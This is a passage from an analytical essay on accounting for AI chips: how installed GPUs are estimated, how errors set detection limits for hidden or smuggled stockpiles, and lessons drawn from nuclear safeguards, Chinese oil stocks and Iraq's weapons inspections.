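The low and high estimates each combine two errors that push the count in the same direction, so the true number is probably well inside the range. But Abilene is unusually well documented. For a site of the same size known only from its cooling equipment, a 1.4-fold error in IT power in either direction would give anything from 282,000 to 552,000 GPUs.

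The power estimate suggests that the 400,000 GB200s in the *Financial Times* report were individual GPUs. A GB200 is strictly a module with two GPUs, so the figure could have meant 800,000 GPUs, which would fit the $40 billion price. But that many would need about 1,670 MW, twice what Epoch AI finds at the site.

The type of chip matters as much as the power. If Abilene held H100s, the same 824 MW could run 567,000 of them, which would be more chips but only a little over half the computing capacity. Epoch AI often has to infer the type from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. Its conversion for Abilene has also changed. In March 2026 it estimated 590 MW and about 510,000 H100e, or 864 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,237 in November. Perhaps some halls had power in March but no chips yet.

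Electricity bills would not be enough to determine how many GPUs are installed at Abilene, because AI data centres use 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average. Anyone who mistook the site's average consumption for its capacity would miss between 80,000 and 160,000 GPUs.

### How much of the world's capacity is on the lists

In early 2025, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues published a dataset of more than 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched the web in successive 12-day windows covering six years, and added company announcements, existing rankings and Chinese-language sources. They estimated that the dataset covered 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity. The systems in the dataset that were in operation held about 1.2 million chips, while public estimates of production ranged from 9.6 million to 13.1 million.

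Epoch AI has since expanded its satellite work. Its data centre hub started with 13 American sites in November 2025, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 the hub covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI data centers*. By late November it covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, and on 3 December Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent.

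That percentage is already a comparison with sales, because Epoch AI has no separate count of all the chips running in the world and estimates the total from its sales database. At roughly 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the 96 sites would hold about 15 million H100e. If that is 46 per cent of all running chips, about 18 million more H100e are elsewhere.

Most of the unlisted computing power is almost certainly in ordinary use. Epoch AI generally leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, and it misses many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a large number of chips. In the earlier dataset, Pilz and colleagues found 43 per cent of Meta's chips but less than 4 per cent of Google's TPUs, leaving nearly 4 million TPUs unlisted. Google used these TPUs in its own data centres and had little reason to advertise where they were, but it had not hidden them from any authority. Nvidia and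 AMD, by contrast, sell to many customers and like to publicise large installations. Coverage has risen since then, and the sites that Epoch AI added were mostly normal data centres that earlier searches had missed.

Coverage is poor for some of the chips that interest export-control officials most. Pilz and colleagues found only about 2 per cent of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Chinese owners may avoid publicity even for chips they bought legally, because earlier announcements of supercomputers led to American sanctions. A smuggled cluster would be missing from the list for a similar reason, so a cluster's absence does not show whether its chips were smuggled or bought legally.

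### The owners called "Other"

Ownership estimates seem to offer a way round the missing sites, because they assign every chip to someone. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud and internet companies own around 60 per cent of the computing capacity and that xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns at least 3 per cent. After CoreWeave and customers in China, roughly a quarter is left. This goes into a category called "Other":

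Other = estimated total sales − chips assigned to named owners

Epoch AI's *FAQ* suggests that smaller cloud companies, of which there are at least dozens, are probably the largest group of these owners. Many of them also own the "sovereign AI" projects that governments outside the United States support, which accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Other owners are scientific laboratories and businesses that want their own hardware. Tesla alone reported capacity equal to 120,000 H100s in September 2025.

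The formula calculates "Other" as total sales minus the chips held by named owners, so the owners' total always equals total sales. Suppose Nvidia sells 100 chips, of which 75 go to named owners and 5 to a shell company that hides them. "Other" is then 25, including the hidden 5, and subtracting all owned chips from all sold chips leaves zero. The result would also be zero if the shell company had hidden 20. A total derived from sales therefore cannot serve as an independent count of installed chips.

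A few entries do rest on separate evidence. Epoch AI estimates xAI's holdings from its analysis of xAI's data centres, and Amazon's holdings partly from its analysis of Amazon's data centres. But it also uses ownership estimates to infer which chips are in other data centres, so it has to keep the two sets of evidence apart to avoid circular reasoning.

The "Other" category, which covers unnamed owners, is sensitive to accounting errors such as one that Epoch AI corrected on 15 April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), some of the data behind its Nvidia estimates were stale and inconsistent, and it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from "Other", so it counted them twice. This inflated both "Other" and the overall total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5 per cent of estimated cumulative world capacity. The correction brought the total back into line with the sales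 database.

Used as a count of installed chips, the uncorrected figures would have shown 1 million H100e more in use than Nvidia and the other makers had sold. If 1 million H100e had really been missing at the time, this overcount would have hidden them, because the numbers of chips sold and installed would have appeared to match. The error was also larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing capacity smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI added that estimate to the ownership data two weeks later, but it could not have been derived from the difference between chips sold and chips installed.

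### Chips waiting for power

Even a perfect count of running chips would be lower than sales, because some delivered chips have nowhere to run. In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that power was the company's biggest problem. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* presents this as an admission that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in. In the longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he says only that a company that can't build fast enough near a power supply "may actually have" such chips. But he then called this "my problem today" and said that Microsoft lacked "warm shells", buildings ready to take the hardware. Microsoft probably did have idle chips, though Nadella didn't say how many.

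By early 2026, chip production seemed to have replaced power as the tightest constraint. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argued this in May and reported that OpenAI's executives had said the same about their own company. Scarcity gives buyers a reason to take whatever chips they can get before a building is ready, so even scarce chips may not be installed at once.

Amazon may have done this later in the year. The commentator Zitron (2026) raised the question in September in *Where're All The AI Chips?*. In October, TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) relayed an allegation that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks a month, although some sites were not ready and lacked electricity. Sunil (2026), in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, valued the idle stock at $5 billion.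 At $50,000 per GPU, that would be 100,000 GPUs, or about 250,000 H100e if they were GB200s, and they would need about 210 MW to run. If the report is right, Amazon's lawful backlog alone was more than a third as large as the median estimate of chips smuggled to China over two years.

Cooling problems can also delay deployment. In early 2025, overheating reportedly delayed many GB200 racks for months after cloud companies had received them. Sales data for that period would have shown a growing stock of chips that could not be matched to working data centres in satellite images.

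### From delivery to operation

CoreWeave gives the best public evidence of the normal delay. In May 2025 it reported about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, it said it had installed more than 50,000 GPUs within weeks of getting access to the buildings. Epoch AI models CoreWeave's delay as one quarter in the first half of 2025, falling to about five weeks by the last quarter. Epoch AI reasons that keeping a quarter's worth of GPUs in storage, at $30,000 to $40,000 or more each, would have tied up billions of dollars.

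Epoch AI assumes a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters for the industry as a whole, but says that detailed evidence is lacking. CoreWeave's figures measure the delay from when the hardware reaches CoreWeave, but Nvidia often records a sale earlier, when it delivers chips to a server maker. In those cases, the delay after Nvidia's sale also includes the time for assembly and shipping.

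The assumed delay between sale and use changes the estimate of chips running worldwide by millions. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. On these assumptions, 4 million to 8 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running, without anyone having hidden them. For Meta alone, Epoch AI estimates that 74 per cent of 2.31 million H100e were running, which leaves about 600,000 idle. Epoch AI derives these shares from assumed delays rather than measuring them.

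The same delay affects more chips as sales grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the previous quarter. If the delay were one quarter, a count of the chips running at the end of September would leave out all 2 million.

Using a single typical delay for every chip also causes an error. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of an industry in which two-thirds of chips wait a year before they start running and the rest start almost at once. Suppose that makers have sold 100 chips in total, up from 33 a year earlier, which is about how fast the world's stock grew in 2025. All 33 of the older chips are running, and so are a third of the 67 sold since, for a total of about 55. An analyst who assumed that every chip waits a year would expect only 33, about 22 too few.

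Backlog estimates can easily go wrong, and Epoch AI's figures for CoreWeave are an example. Epoch AI writes that CoreWeave had another 79,000 GPUs awaiting power at the end of 2025, but its estimates of 497,000 running GPUs and 520,000 in total leave room for only 23,000. The 79,000 appears to be everything CoreWeave would install in the following quarter. Epoch AI's stated method counts only the roughly 40 per cent due within five weeks, which would be about 26,000 to 38,000 GPUs.

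### Failures, retirements, resale and spares

Chips also leave service, but the public estimates include little information on how many. For CoreWeave, Epoch AI assumes that half of the 17,000 GPUs the company had in 2022 retired during 2023, that none of those added in 2023 retired in 2024, and that no capacity will retire in 2026. Its CoreWeave model has no separate rates for failures, resale or spares, which in effect sets them to zero.

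Retirement rates are plausibly low for now because most AI chips are less than three years old. CNAS also reports that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, so owners have good reason to keep old chips running. Meta has said it will extend the life of some older data centres because it cannot get enough new servers. Depreciation periods are a poor guide to how long chips last. Epoch AI uses a six-year period for xAI's Colossus site, but a chip can fail in its first month or keep working after its book value reaches zero.

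Failures matter more as the stock grows. If, for illustration, 3 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 failed in a year, an analyst who assumed no failures would count 600,000 H100e as missing. Chips supplied as warranty replacements complicate the count further because they may not appear as new sales.

Resale within a country does not change the national balance, but it can make ownership estimates wrong, since these generally assign each chip to its first buyer. Satellite images would not help correct them, because an operator that replaces old chips with new ones in the same building may leave its cooling and power supply unchanged, and nothing visible from outside would show where the old chips went.

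Spare chips are kept in the data centre but draw no power, so a count based on megawatts leaves them out. If a site like Abilene kept 2 per cent of its GPUs as spares, that would be about 8,000 chips, as many as the entire unexplained gap in the invented country's balance.

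## How large a stockpile must be before the balance shows it

Every term in the balance is uncertain, so the gap would rarely be exactly zero even if nobody had hidden a chip. To judge whether a gap is evidence of a hidden stockpile, an analyst has to compare it with its standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate.

### How errors combine

Errors with unrelated causes partly cancel, because one term may be too high while another is too low. Their combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

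standard error of the gap = √(a² + b² + c² + …)

Here a, b and c are the standard errors of the terms in the balance. The formula treats added and subtracted terms the same way, because an error in either can raise or lower the gap. The table applies the formula to the invented country, using illustrative errors.

| Term | Chips | Standard error | In chips | Squared (millions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
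| Opening declared stock | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Imports | 60,000 | 3% | 1,800 | 3.24 |
| Re-exports | 15,000 | 10% | 1,500 | 2.25 |
| Retirements | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Closing declared stock | 132,000 | 2% | 2,640 | 6.97 |
| **Gap** | **8,000** | | **3,800** | **14.46** |

Simply adding the five errors would give about 7,900 chips, twice the gap's correct standard error of 3,800. Squaring the errors before adding them also gives the largest one most of the weight. Retirements have the highest percentage error in the table, but a perfect record of them would reduce the standard error only to about 3,700. Halving the error in the closing count would reduce it to about 3,000.

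### The detection limit

The analyst also needs a rule for when a gap is large enough to investigate. One option is a threshold of 1.645 standard errors, or about 6,300 chips for the invented country. If the errors are normally distributed, 5 per cent of gaps will exceed this threshold even when nobody is hiding chips.

A stockpile of exactly 6,300 chips would set off this alarm only half the time, because the errors are as likely to push the measured gap below the threshold as above it. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the stockpile has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

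detection limit = (1.645 + 1.645) × standard error of the gap ≈ 3.3 × standard error of the gap

That comes to about 12,500 chips. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to nuclear accounting, illustrates this with two bell curves, one for balances with nothing missing and one shifted by a loss. The same shift is much easier to see when the curves are narrow.

The invented country's measured gap of 8,000 would set off the alarm, but correcting the mismatched reporting dates reduces the gap to 4,000, which is too small to set it off.

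The limit depends on the false-alarm and detection rates the analyst chooses. It falls to 2.1 standard errors with 10 per cent false alarms and 80 per cent detection, and rises to 4.0 with 1 per cent false alarms and 95 per cent detection.

### The world at the end of 2025

Makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If analysts know both the amount made and the amount accounted for with a standard error of 5 per cent, or 1 million H100e each, the gap between the two has a standard error of √2 million, or about 1.4 million. The detection limit is then about 4.7 million H100e, roughly seven times the median estimate of the total computing capacity smuggled into China.

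| Standard error of each term | Standard error of the gap (H100e) | Detection limit (H100e) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7% | 200,000 | 650,000 |
| 1% | 280,000 | 930,000 |
| 2% | 570,000 | 1.9 million |
| 5% | 1.4 million | 4.7 million |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 9.3 million |

To reliably detect a stockpile of the median size, 660,000 H100e, analysts would need a combined standard error of about 200,000, or 1 per cent of the stock. With 5 per cent errors in both the production and deployment estimates, they would flag a stockpile of that size about 12 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if there were no stockpile.

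Even if every chipmaker gave a government its exact sales figures, the limit would fall only to 3.3 million as long as the error in the chips accounted for stayed at 5 per cent.

For outsiders, even a 5 per cent error may be optimistic. Most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's sales database extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, which implies a standard error of roughly 25 per cent for each estimate. A total of 25 equally large estimates would have an error of 5 per cent only if their errors were independent. Nvidia's October 2025 disclosure showed that Epoch AI's model was about 7 per cent too low in H100e, even though Nvidia is the best-documented maker. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was too high by 1.1 million chips, or about 730,000 H100e, which is more than the median smuggling estimate.

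Deployment is even harder to estimate than production for anyone who has to infer which chips are running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes a delay of one quarter between sale and use, which alone leaves about 4 million H100e sold but not yet running. A government would avoid most of this uncertainty if it collected declarations of stored chips as well as running ones.

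Koopmanschap and Barten used their world balance to set an approximate upper limit of a million hidden chips. By the same reasoning, with standard errors of 5 per cent on both sides of the balance, a limit that held 95 per cent of the time would be about 3.3 million chips.

### One country and one company

When both terms have a 5 per cent error, the detection limit is about 23 per cent of the stock, whatever the stock's size. A balance that covers a smaller stock therefore has a smaller limit in chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the share of computing capacity that has ended up in the United States since 2022 at 72 per cent, and China's share at about 10 per cent. If the United States also had 72 per cent of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, its limit would be about 3.3 million H100e, which is more than even a high estimate of China's entire stock.

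For China, smuggled chips would appear as a surplus over lawful supply. Lawful imports and domestic production came to roughly 1.2 million H100e, and the median smuggling estimate would bring the true stock to about 1.86 million. Errors of 5 per cent on these two figures are 60,000 and 93,000, so the difference has a standard error of about 111,000 and the detection limit is around 360,000. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be easy to see, but the low estimate of 290,000 might not be. The median would still be detectable with errors of up to 9 per cent on each figure, compared with 0.7 per cent for the world balance.

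Even 9 per cent accuracy would be hard to achieve. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four, and with 20 per cent errors in both production and deployment, the smallest stockpile the balance could reveal in China would be about 1.5 million H100e. The count would also have to include chips whose owners are concealing them, and published ownership data do not provide such a count. At launch, the database described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* left smuggled chips out of its totals for China, and the figure later added for them came from the smuggling model.

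A single company can be easier to check. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. If both numbers had a standard error of 5 per cent, the detection limit would be about 26,500 chips. The gap of about 50,000 is nearly twice that, so measurement error is unlikely to explain it unless one of the counts left something out. But the gap does not show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's smuggling model includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

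### When the stock grows

The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures. If the stock grows at that rate during 2026, it will reach about 52 million H100e by the end of the year. With the same 5 per cent errors, the detection limit will rise from 4.7 million to about 12 million H100e, or 60 per cent of everything makers had sold by the end of 2025. Detecting a stockpile of 660,000 H100e would require a combined error of 0.4 per cent, down from 1 per cent for the end-2025 stock.

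How much this matters depends on the purpose of the search. The limit remains 23 per cent of the stock, and a fixed stockpile becomes a smaller share of the world's capacity as others build more. That may reassure a government worried about falling behind a rival, but it does not help the parties to an agreement that bans AI systems above a certain size, because a stockpile large enough to build such a system remains large enough however many chips others own.

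### Errors that do not cancel

The square-root formula fails when several estimates share a mistake. An analyst who assumes that H100s cost $30,000 when they cost $25,000 will count too few chips in every quarter, and these errors will not cancel when the quarters are added up.

The detection limit depends heavily on whether the errors in quarterly sales estimates are independent. The quarterly data behind Epoch AI's estimates put sales of H100s and H200s at 2.67 million in 2024, and each quarter's 90 per cent interval implies a standard error of about 10 per cent. If the four errors were independent, the annual total would have a standard error of about 132,000 chips, and the detection limit would be 430,000. If they all came from the same source, the standard error would be about 262,000 and the detection limit 860,000. Neither limit allows for error in the count of installed chips.

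The second case is probably closer to the truth, because Epoch AI uses one price range, $25,000 to $32,000, for all of 2024. That range alone implies a standard error of about 7.5 per cent. If the price error is the same in all four quarters and the remaining error is independent from quarter to quarter, the standard error for the year is about 8 per cent, or 220,000 chips.

The public figures contain several biases, which are errors that push every estimate in the same direction. Leaving out smaller chipmakers makes the production estimate too low, which could hide a real stockpile, while ignoring failed chips makes the gap between production and deployment too large. Epoch AI's double count of Oracle's chips, worth 1 million H100e, was also a bias, and it would have remained in every later total if nobody had found it.

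### Repeating the balance

Suppose the invented country's figures stay the same for four years and someone removes 4,000 chips each year. Each year's loss is far below the detection limit of 12,500 chips. The total loss reaches 16,000 chips after four years, while the random errors grow more slowly.

Each year's closing stock count is the next year's opening count, so the intermediate counts cancel in the four-year total. The remaining errors are those in the first and last counts and in four years of imports, re-exports and retirements. If these errors are independent, the total gap has a standard error of about 5,800, which puts the detection limit at about 19,200. The loss of 16,000 would then have a good chance of setting off an alarm, but less than the 95 per cent the standard requires.

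Suppose the 3 per cent error in imports comes from one wrong price used in all four years. The import errors then add up to 7,200 chips instead of 3,600, and the limit rises to about 28,000. If differences in dates also create a false gap of 4,000 chips every year, the four balances will show a total of 16,000 missing chips even if nobody took any. More years of the same data would make the false result look more certain. To find the bias, the analyst needs a different source, such as delivery records or a disclosure from the chipmaker.

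The high-bandwidth memory left over in the *AI Chip Components* data, after subtracting what four chip designers used, behaves similarly. Epoch AI considers the annual residuals more reliable than the quarterly ones, and puts the chance that measured use exceeded supply for the whole of 2025 at around 5 per cent. The residual was about 10 per cent of supply, so its standard error must have been around 6 per cent of supply, and the detection limit about 20 per cent of a year's output.

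A longer accounting period can also hide a short burst of stockpiling. The memory that Samsung shipped to China in December 2024 was about a fifth of the world's supply for that quarter, but it would be only about a twentieth of a year's supply at that quarter's rate, so an annual balance could easily miss it.

### A slow build-up

If someone removes 12,500 chips from the invented country in a single year, the annual alarm has a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. If they spread the removal evenly over four years, at about 3,100 chips a year, each annual balance has only about a 20 per cent chance of raising an alarm. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in four years is about 60 per cent. If no chips were removed, the chance of at least one false alarm over the same period would be 19 per cent.

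A cumulative test does better, with about a 69 per cent chance of detection, but only after the fourth year. By then the owner has had three years to use some of the chips. Nuclear inspectors call the quick removal abrupt diversion and the slow one protracted diversion. Testing for both makes sense, but each additional test can raise a false alarm, so the thresholds have to rise to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent.

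Market growth makes a slow build-up easier to hide. If a country diverts 2 per cent of its imports each year, the number of chips it takes grows with imports, but the diverted chips remain the same small percentage of the figures inspectors examine.

### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors have used this test for decades, comparing material unaccounted for (MUF) with its standard error, sigma-MUF. According to *Unsafeguardable*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a significant quantity as 8 kilograms of plutonium and aims to detect within a month a diversion of plutonium that is ready for use. The goals also specify a detection probability and a false-alarm probability, though *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes these as provisional guidelines, not requirements.

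The IAEA's detection goals are hardest to meet at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and separates the plutonium as it moves through tanks and pipes, so inspectors have to measure the material instead of just counting fuel rods. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an influential analysis of the problem, *Are IAEA Safeguards on Bulk-Handling Facilities Effective?* According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, Miller concluded that the IAEA could not meet its goals at large plutonium plants because of both political and technical obstacles.

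The reason is the amount of material. Suppose a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the gap has a standard error of 1 per cent of that, or 80 kilograms. The detection limit is then about 260 kilograms, enough for about 33 bombs at 8 kilograms each. To detect a single bomb's worth, inspectors would need a standard error of 2.4 kilograms, or 0.03 per cent. Nuclear Engineering International gives the uncertainty as 1 to 10 per cent for neutron counting and similar techniques, and 0.1 to 1 per cent for the best laboratory analysis. Even a standard error of 0.1 per cent would mean a detection limit of about 26 kilograms.

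One remedy is for the agency to close the balance much more often, which inspectors call near-real-time accountancy. In a month the same plant would separate about 670 kilograms, and a 1 per cent error would give a limit of about 22 kilograms, ignoring errors in measuring what is still inside the equipment. That is far below the annual limit of 260 kilograms but still above 8 kilograms, and more frequent balances do little against a bias or a diversion spread over the whole year. The agency also relies on cameras and seals, which can show that nobody removed material even when the measurements cannot.

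Experts disagreed about whether this was enough. J. E. Lovett's article in the American Physical Society's July 1990 newsletter was titled *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can be Effective* (APS 1990). The IAEA Bulletin (1990) predicted that automation would make some material less accessible to inspectors, and discussed new procedures for taking inventory while a plant was running. In 2004 the IAEA reported that its advisory group had found the safeguards criteria "basically sound". *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* responds that the agency should not neglect basic accounting at declared plants in favour of newer methods.

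The historical record gives the defenders some support. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of the IAEA's system. The weaker version that preceded it failed repeatedly, but those failures involved secret facilities that inspectors were not visiting. This is only limited evidence about reprocessing plants, because a diversion smaller than the measurement error might never be discovered.

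### Where chips differ from plutonium

Nuclear inspectors check for missing items before they measure anything. Because chips are countable, that check could provide most of the verification for them. If the invented country had exact records and inspectors counted every chip, the detection limit would be a single chip. The limits in the millions apply to estimates based on prices, customs data and megawatts.

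If chipmakers reported chips by model and data centres reported them by site, those records could reduce the error in ways that no instrument could for plutonium. The remaining errors would come from mistaken or dishonest records and from chips that inspectors had not seen. Inspectors could limit the error from unseen chips by checking a random sample of individual chips.

Chips are harder to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because they are spread across thousands of buildings, while large-scale reprocessing takes place at a few plants. They also have no agreed equivalent of the significant quantity. If an agreement set it at 100,000 H100e, about a tenth of the capacity at Abilene, a world balance at the end of 2025 would have needed a combined standard error of about 30,000 H100e, or 0.15 per cent, to detect a stockpile of that size, and estimates from public data are far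 less precise.

### What an alarm is worth

How much an alarm reveals depends on how many countries are hiding chips, as well as on the test's error rates. If a test with 5 per cent false alarms and 95 per cent detection is applied to 1,000 national balances, and 50 of them come from countries with a stockpile at the detection limit, it will catch 47.5 of those 50 on average. It will also give false alarms for 5 per cent of the 950 balances from honest countries, which is another 47.5, so half of all alarms will be false.

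About 16 per cent of alarms would be correct if 1 per cent of countries were hiding stockpiles, and about 83 per cent if 20 per cent were. Alarms are also less reliable when stockpiles are smaller. If 5 per cent of countries were hiding chips, as originally assumed, but each hid only half the detection limit, the test would catch half of those countries and about a third of alarms would be correct.

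The absence of an alarm is more informative, at least about large stockpiles. In the original example, 905 countries pass the test, and only 2.5 of them, or about 0.3 per cent, are hiding a stockpile at the limit. For the world balance with 5 per cent errors, though, passing the test would rule out only stockpiles of around 4.7 million H100e or more.

Officials could raise the threshold so that only 1 per cent of honest countries set off an alarm. If they still wanted 95 per cent detection, 83 per cent of alarms would be correct, but the world detection limit would rise to about 5.6 million H100e. It would probably be better to keep the lower threshold and treat an alarm as a reason to ask for records or visit a site.

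A second balance with independent errors would also help. If it set off an alarm too, the chance that the country was hiding a stockpile would rise from 50 to 95 per cent. But if a wrong import price caused the first alarm, a second balance that used the same price would probably set off another false alarm, and officials would learn almost nothing from it.

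## What unexplained gaps turned out to mean: oil, weapons and chips

Most gaps have dull causes, so officials who follow up an alarm should first ask for the records that could reveal those causes.

### The order of checks

The checks begin with dates and units, followed by double counting, makers' stock, goods in transit, re-exports, uninstalled stock and losses. Concealment comes last because it rarely leaves a record of its own, and the case for it rests partly on ruling out the other explanations. The table shows these checks applied to the invented country, whose balance for 2026 had an unexplained gap of 8,000 chips. The date error comes from the earlier example, and the other corrections are hypothetical.

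| Check | Record that would settle it | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---:|
| Dates and units | Delivery notes with the date, model and number of chips | −4,000 |
| Double counting | Serial numbers from every owner and tenant | +1,200 |
| Makers' stock | The maker's stock ledger, by model | 0 |
| Goods in transit | Air waybills and customs-warehouse receipts | −1,500 |
| Re-exports | Export permits, matched with import declarations abroad | −1,000 |
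| Uninstalled stock | A count of the boxes in each warehouse | −500 |
| Losses | Warranty returns and scrap certificates | −700 |
| **Still unexplained** | | **1,500** |

Correcting for double counting makes this gap larger, because an owner and its tenant had both declared the same 1,200 chips. Without that correction, only 300 chips would be missing at the end, and most officials would probably stop investigating. It is therefore important to finish the list even when the gap looks small.

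Makers' stock is zero here because the country makes no chips. In a world balance it could easily be over a million chips, since Nvidia alone may have held that many finished ones at the start of 2026.

Some of these records are weak evidence on their own. An export form needs a matching record from the importing country, and the best proof that a chip failed comes from the manufacturer that took it back.

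Inspectors also need to check how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. If a company says that its 10,000 missing chips are in a warehouse, inspectors have to count 10,000 chips there. Seeing a warehouse full of boxes shows that the explanation is possible, but not that it accounts for the whole gap.

The last 1,500 chips could still be unaccounted for because of a mistake that nobody has found. To conclude that someone hid them, officials would want positive evidence, such as a forged document or one of the chips turning up in the wrong place.

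### Chinese crude oil

China publishes how much crude oil it produces, imports and refines, but not how much it stores. Analysts estimate the change in its stocks by subtraction, ignoring its small exports:

change in stocks = production + imports − refinery use

According to official figures, China produced about 216 million tonnes of crude oil in 2025, imported 578 million and refined 738 million. That leaves 56 million tonnes, which is roughly 410 million barrels, or about 1.1 million barrels a day. A 1 per cent error in the refining figure would change this result by 13 per cent.

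Satellites provide a separate check. Many large oil tanks have roofs that float on the oil and sink as the tank empties, so the wall casts a longer shadow on the roof. Companies such as Kayrros and Ursa Space use images or radar to measure the roofs' height and calculate how much oil is below.

For the second quarter of 2025, the subtraction gives an increase in China's oil stocks of about 140 million barrels. The International Energy Agency, which draws on satellite data for countries that do not publish their stocks, put the increase at 82 million. Both methods indicate that China was storing oil quickly, but the satellite-based figure was about 60 per cent of the one from subtraction.

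Satellite estimates of China's oil stocks can be too low because satellites can't measure oil in underground caverns, which China uses for part of its strategic reserve, or in tanks with fixed roofs. Subtracting reported refinery use from supply gives too high a figure if refineries use more oil than they report. Clyde Russell, a Reuters columnist who regularly publishes this calculation, cautions that some of the surplus probably went to plants missing from the official data. Small independent refiners have had tax reasons to under-report.

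Errors in the import figures could have the opposite effect. Traders have sometimes declared heavy crude as bitumen blend, and any crude declared as another product is missing from the import figures. Relabelling Iranian crude as Malaysian is common but doesn't change the total as long as customs still counts it as crude.

Analysts also need a starting figure for the total stock. In 2016 the American company Orbital Insight used satellite images to estimate that China had about 600 million barrels of oil in storage, far more than many analysts had assumed. It found roughly 2,100 tanks, while a widely used industry database listed about 500.

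Even a perfect figure for the increase would not show what the oil was for. Some of it goes into the state's strategic reserve, some goes into commercial tanks, and some fills new pipelines. China does not have to declare its oil stocks to any outside authority, so they are undisclosed rather than undeclared. Daily records from each refinery and readings from each tank would settle most of the disagreement, and the Chinese government could presumably collect both.

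### Iraq's missing weapons

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and let international inspectors supervise their destruction. The inspectors drew up material balances by adding up what Iraq had made or imported, then subtracting what it had used in war, what they had seen it destroy, and what it could prove it had destroyed without them.

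In 1995, this method exposed Iraq's secret biological weapons programme. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. Inspectors could not find about 17 tonnes of the media. Iraq had denied having a programme, but in July it admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons.

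Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002 under Hans Blix. By then much of the dispute concerned old weapons. On 27 January 2003, Blix told the Security Council that an Iraqi air force document recorded 13,000 chemical bombs dropped between 1983 and 1988, while Iraq had declared using 19,500. If the document was right, 6,500 bombs containing about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for.

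Blix called these quantities unaccounted for, and on 14 February he said that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist." He did not exclude the possibility either, and said Iraq should hand over any such weapons or provide credible evidence that they were gone. His inspectors had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions.

Anthrax was even harder to account for. Iraq said that it had produced about 8,500 litres and destroyed it all in 1991, but it had little evidence for either claim. Blix thought there were strong indications that Iraq had produced more and had kept some after the declared destruction date. Iraq proposed testing the soil where it said it had poured the anthrax away, but Blix pointed out on 7 March that the results would be open to interpretation. Inspectors would also have to establish how much Iraq had made.

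The American and British governments treated the gaps as strong evidence that Iraq still had the weapons. On 5 February, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, said that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax but that earlier inspectors estimated it could have produced 25,000. He also gave what he called a conservative estimate that Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent. On 18 March, Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, listed the missing items in Parliament and called the idea that Saddam Hussein had unilaterally destroyed the weapons "palpably absurd".

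But Iraq had mostly destroyed its undeclared weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, published its main report in 2004. The group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign that it had resumed production. Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining biological agent too, in 1991 or 1992, but the group lacked the evidence to document this fully.

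Some old weapons did remain. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs in Iraq between 2004 and 2011. All dated from before 1991, and many were corroded. They were remnants of the old programme, not the active stockpile Powell had described.

Much of the gap came from the way Iraq destroyed its weapons. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed large quantities, partly to hide how much it had made, so it had reason not to keep good records. When Iraq later wanted to prove the destruction, it had few documents, and its earlier lies had given inspectors good reason to doubt its witnesses.

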